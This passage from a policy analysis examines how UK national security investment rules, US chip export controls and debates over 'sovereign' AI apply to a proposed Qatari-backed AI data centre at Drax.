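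A foreign demand for customers' data is more likely to come from the US government than from Qatar's. Macfarlanes' *Data centres at the intersection of sovereignty and innovation* lists exposure to foreign legal claims and subpoenas as a reason to keep sensitive data in a sovereign environment. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, even if it is stored abroad. Brookfield Asset Management has its head office in New York, but whether the law would reach the data of Radiant's customers depends on how much control Brookfield has over Radiant's systems. An American tenant would raise the same problem more directly. Qatar could order Qai to hand over whatever information it holds, but an investor normally receives accounts and contracts rather than customers' files.

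### What the National Security and Investment Act covers

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 has been in force since January 2022. It lets the government impose conditions on a deal, block it or unwind it, as Hill Dickinson's *Upcoming changes to the National Security and Investment Act* explains.

In 17 sectors, including defence, energy, AI and data infrastructure, buyers must notify the government and wait for approval before completing certain purchases. The duty applies when a buyer's shares or votes in a company:

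- rise above 25%;
- rise above 50%;
- reach 75%; or
- allow the buyer to pass or block the company's resolutions alone.

Completing such a deal without approval is a criminal offence, and the purchase is legally void, according to Reed Smith's *Key outcomes of the government’s response*.

The government can also call in deals that don't require notification if it reasonably suspects a national security risk. It can do so up to five years after completion, but only within six months of learning of the deal. This power covers small stakes that give a buyer "material influence" over a company's policy. It also covers assets, including land, as Magee points out in *UK Government responds to NSIA Consultation*. Companies can voluntarily notify the government of these deals to find out whether it will call them in.

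Few deals are blocked or made subject to conditions. The Cabinet Office received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up from 1,143 the year before (White & Case's *UK FDI*). It cleared 95.6% of those it reviewed without further action (Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026)). The government issued nine final orders that year, which are legal decisions that impose conditions on a deal or block it, and only one was a prohibition (Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026)).

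Buyers with links to the UK, China and the US dominate the cases the government examines closely. In RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, Dan Spacie describes the screening system as one of "cases, not countries". Disruption to critical infrastructure, or dependence on a foreign owner for it, is the most relevant to Drax of the harms he lists as most concerning to the government.

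In December 2025 an MP asked what ownership safeguards the government planned for large data centres. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres*, replied for the government that data infrastructure was already one of the 17 compulsory areas. That is correct, but the current definition mainly covers companies that handle data for listed public bodies, so a company renting AI chips to private customers could fall outside it.

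Ministers plan to close this gap. After consulting on changes to the compulsory sectors, the government decided to add all third-party-operated data centres, according to its published response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). Some respondents wanted to exempt sites too small to matter, but the government refused because a small site can be critical and one group could buy many of them. The change needs secondary legislation, which was still to come when Spacie wrote in late September.

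### Which steps at Drax would need notice

| Step | Compulsory notice under the 2021 rules? | Under the planned rules? | Could the government call it in? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drax leases or sells land to the venture | No | No | Yes |
| The partners set up a new project company | Probably not, since it has no business yet | Probably not | Possibly |
| An investor buys 10% of the project company and gets a board seat | No | No | Yes, if this brings material influence |
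| An investor buys more than 25% once the data centre is running | Only if it handles data for listed public bodies, or falls in another sector | Yes | Yes |
| One partner goes from 50% to a majority once it is running | As above | Yes | Yes |

Even under the planned rules, a foreign state could pay for a new data centre without having to notify anyone, but would need approval to buy an identical one a year after it opened. This is because the Act covers acquisitions, and a newly formed company with no activities gives the government little to screen.

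The land lease is therefore the best early opportunity for a review. The government has said it is more interested in land near sensitive sites, and this land is part of the estate of Britain's largest power station. The partners also have good reason to notify the lease voluntarily, because few lenders would want to put £1.75bn into the first phase (the amount implied by 70% debt) if ministers could still impose conditions or unwind the deal years later.

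A later sale is easier to screen. If Qai sold its share to another country's fund, the buyer would have to notify the government once the new rules applied and its holding counted as more than 25%. This percentage may differ from the buyer's share of the money invested, because the Act generally attributes a holding company's stake to an investor only if the investor has a majority stake in that company. It can, however, add together the rights of partners who act jointly. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* notes that the Act can apply to companies based outside the UK, so selling shares in the venture itself, perhaps in Doha, would not necessarily avoid it.

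The partners would already have to notify the government if they bought more than a quarter of the company that owns Drax's generators, because the energy rules cover large power stations. Nothing published suggests they plan such a purchase.

Neither the government nor the partners have announced a national security review of the project, and the approvals that Stan lists for the first phase do not specifically include one. Outsiders can infer little from this, because the government publishes its final orders but does not usually comment on reviews in progress, and the partners have not yet announced a lease or a project company.

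### The conditions on e& and Vodafone

The closest precedent is the 14.6% stake in Vodafone built up by e&, a telecoms group majority-owned by the United Arab Emirates' federal sovereign wealth fund. In 2023 an agreement between the companies gave e& a seat on Vodafone's board.

In its January 2024 notice of final order, the UK government treated e&'s ability to materially influence Vodafone's policy as a national security risk, citing Vodafone's place in British telecoms and its work for the government. The order let e& keep its shares, but Vodafone had to set up a national security committee to oversee sensitive work, and the companies had to meet requirements on the make-up of the board.

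This decision matters for Drax because a stake well below 25% was enough to trigger scrutiny, so Qai could not avoid it just by taking a small share. It also matters because the government dealt with the risk by restricting the investor's access and influence rather than blocking the investment.

Similar conditions would suit a data centre. The government could require a security committee of people with clearance, keep Qai's directors away from information about sensitive customers, and insist that Radiant run the site from Britain. It could also require approval before the operator changed.

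Vodafone already ran a national network and worked for the state when e& invested, whereas the data centre at Drax has no customers. A minister would therefore find it hard to justify strict conditions on it. The case for conditions would be much stronger if the NHS or the Ministry of Defence later became a customer, but a new customer is not an acquisition and would not by itself let the government use the Act. The public body could instead write its own security terms into the contract.

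### American rules on the chips

The US requires an export licence for chips sent to Qatar but generally not for chips sent to Britain, probably even if their owner is Qatari.

The main US rule based on ownership, introduced in October 2023, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a company in almost any country if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Qatar is not in that group, so the rule does not apply to Qatari companies in Britain.

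That could change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave its easiest terms to companies with both their operations and their parent in a close allied country. A British data centre with a Qatari parent might not have qualified for those terms. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. A new version of the rule would give Brookfield a reason to hold the majority of the venture or to let the tenant buy the chips.

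The existing rules limit what an owner can do with the chips after delivery. Moving them from Yorkshire to Doha would be a re-export and would need a US licence. This gives British customers some protection against Qatar removing its hardware, but it also gives the US government more direct legal control over the chips than the UK government has, even if no American company owns any of them.

### What "sovereign" means

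Supporters and rivals of the project use "sovereign" to mean different things. BriefGlance's *Brookfield Launches Radiant to Build Global AI Factories with $100B Fund* defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to control its infrastructure, data and talent "independent of foreign technology providers". Radiant builds on Nvidia's systems, so it could not provide sovereign AI in that sense anywhere outside the United States.

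British competitors prefer a test based on control. In Data Centre Review's *Carbon3.ai commits £1bn to sovereign AI data centre network in the UK*, Tom Humphreys, chief executive of the data centre company Carbon3.ai, describes putting infrastructure "back under UK control". Carbon3.ai uses that claim to sell its data centres, so it has an interest in a strict definition, just as Drax does in a loose one.

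When Canada invited proposals for large AI data centres, it asked about Canadian control of the project, storage of data in Canada and reliance on Canadian suppliers, according to DLA Piper's *Canada data centres* (2026). Drax would get a mixed result under similar British criteria. The data could stay in Britain, but the capital and chips would be mostly foreign. Radiant has its headquarters in Britain, but Brookfield's fund and its other shareholders are largely foreign.

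Britain has no equivalent ownership test for data centres. The government made them critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but this does not limit who may own them. The security test in the UK Data Centre Covenant covers how data centres behave. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), they should give the NHS and other public services secure and reliable access to compute, work with the National Cyber Security Centre, share information with the government and join exercises on prioritising essential services.

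This is a better test than ownership for the Treasury's concern, a global shortage of compute. In a shortage, the NHS could use a Qatari-owned data centre with capacity reserved for public services, but not a British-owned one with a long contract to serve an American company. But the Covenant is voluntary (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*), and the government has not yet defined the "strategic" sites that must meet the Covenant's tests to get help.

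On current plans, Drax can fairly claim that it would add to computing capacity in Britain, but it has not shown that the capacity would be under British control, or even that British users would get any of it. A contract reserving a share for British users would strengthen its case more than a change of investor would.

### The argument over Qatari money

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* recommends that Britain attract new investment in AI infrastructure quickly and spread it widely to reduce risk. It warns that waiting until demand is high would be too late. Qatari investment fits this approach because most of Britain's other big data centre investors are American. QIA can also wait longer for a return than most funds.

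CITP's *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026) is more cautious. It treats ownership as part of digital sovereignty and discusses investing in Britain's own digital infrastructure as an alternative to relying on foreign capital. Britain could pay for control of a few important sites, but probably not for all of them. Replacing Qai in the first phase might take £375m, which British pension funds or the state could find. All 6 GW of the government's target would cost £150bn at the first phase's £25m per megawatt, which is less than Epoch AI's figures imply. If equity funded 30% of that, it would come to £45bn.

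Supporters can also say, mostly correctly, that taxpayers would not pay for construction. The public could still pay indirectly, for backup power if the data centre took electricity from the station on cold evenings, or through rent if public bodies became customers.

If Gulf funds serve their governments' foreign policy, as Roll argues, Qatar could use its investments to put pressure on Britain, for example by threatening to withdraw them. Britain saw a mild example of such pressure in November 2022, when the Financial Times reported that Qatar was reviewing its investments in London after Transport for London banned Qatari advertisements over the country's treatment of gay people and migrant workers. Qatar did not withdraw from London.

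A finished data centre would give Qatar little leverage over Britain. An investor has the most power before it builds and loses much of it once the money is spent, a pattern the economist Raymond Vernon called the "obsolescing bargain". Qatar could not move the building, and would need an American licence to take the chips. In a serious dispute, Britain could freeze Qatar's assets, as it froze those of Libya's sovereign wealth fund in 2011. The larger risk comes from the phases not yet built. If Drax, its workers and local politicians were counting on another £17.5bn, the investors could ask for a lot in return.

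**Profits going abroad.** A 12% return on Qai's £375m would send about £45m a year to Qatar. That cost is small compared with the cost of the chips, which would account for about £1.7bn of the first phase, would almost all be imported, and would need replacing every five years or so. British ownership would keep the £45m in the UK, but the chips would still have to be imported.

The local benefits are also modest. Clark and colleagues cite a £10bn campus at Blyth in Northumberland that is expected to create 400 permanent jobs on site. At the same ratio, £2.5bn at Drax would create 100 jobs, but the number would probably be lower because so much of that money is for chips.

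Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch have documented unpaid wages and poorly investigated deaths among migrant workers in Qatar. Human Rights Watch has also reported on rules that require women to get a male guardian's permission for some basic decisions. Defenders of the investment can reply that Britain already accepts about £40bn from Qatar, and that rejecting one data centre would not help a worker in Doha. The first point is better evidence that Britain is inconsistent than a reason to accept more Qatari money. The second is probably true of Drax alone, but it would also be true of almost any single investment.

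Under the Act, ministers can intervene only to protect national security, so people who object to Qatari money on purely moral grounds have to persuade Brookfield's clients, the future tenant or Parliament instead.

The UK's dependence on the site would grow with its capacity. The first phase would be less than 2% of the government's 6 GW target, so losing it would cause only minor disruption. A finished 1 GW site would equal about a sixth of the target, and losing that much capacity in a shortage could be serious.

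The government doesn't have to settle the matter now, because each later phase may need more land, which would create another deal to call in. The partners also want faster access to power and planning, and the Covenant lets ministers ask for something in exchange, such as Drax reserving capacity for public services and accepting limits on its investors' access. Ministers will have the most leverage before the partners make a final investment decision, while the project still needs the government's help and nobody has spent much money.
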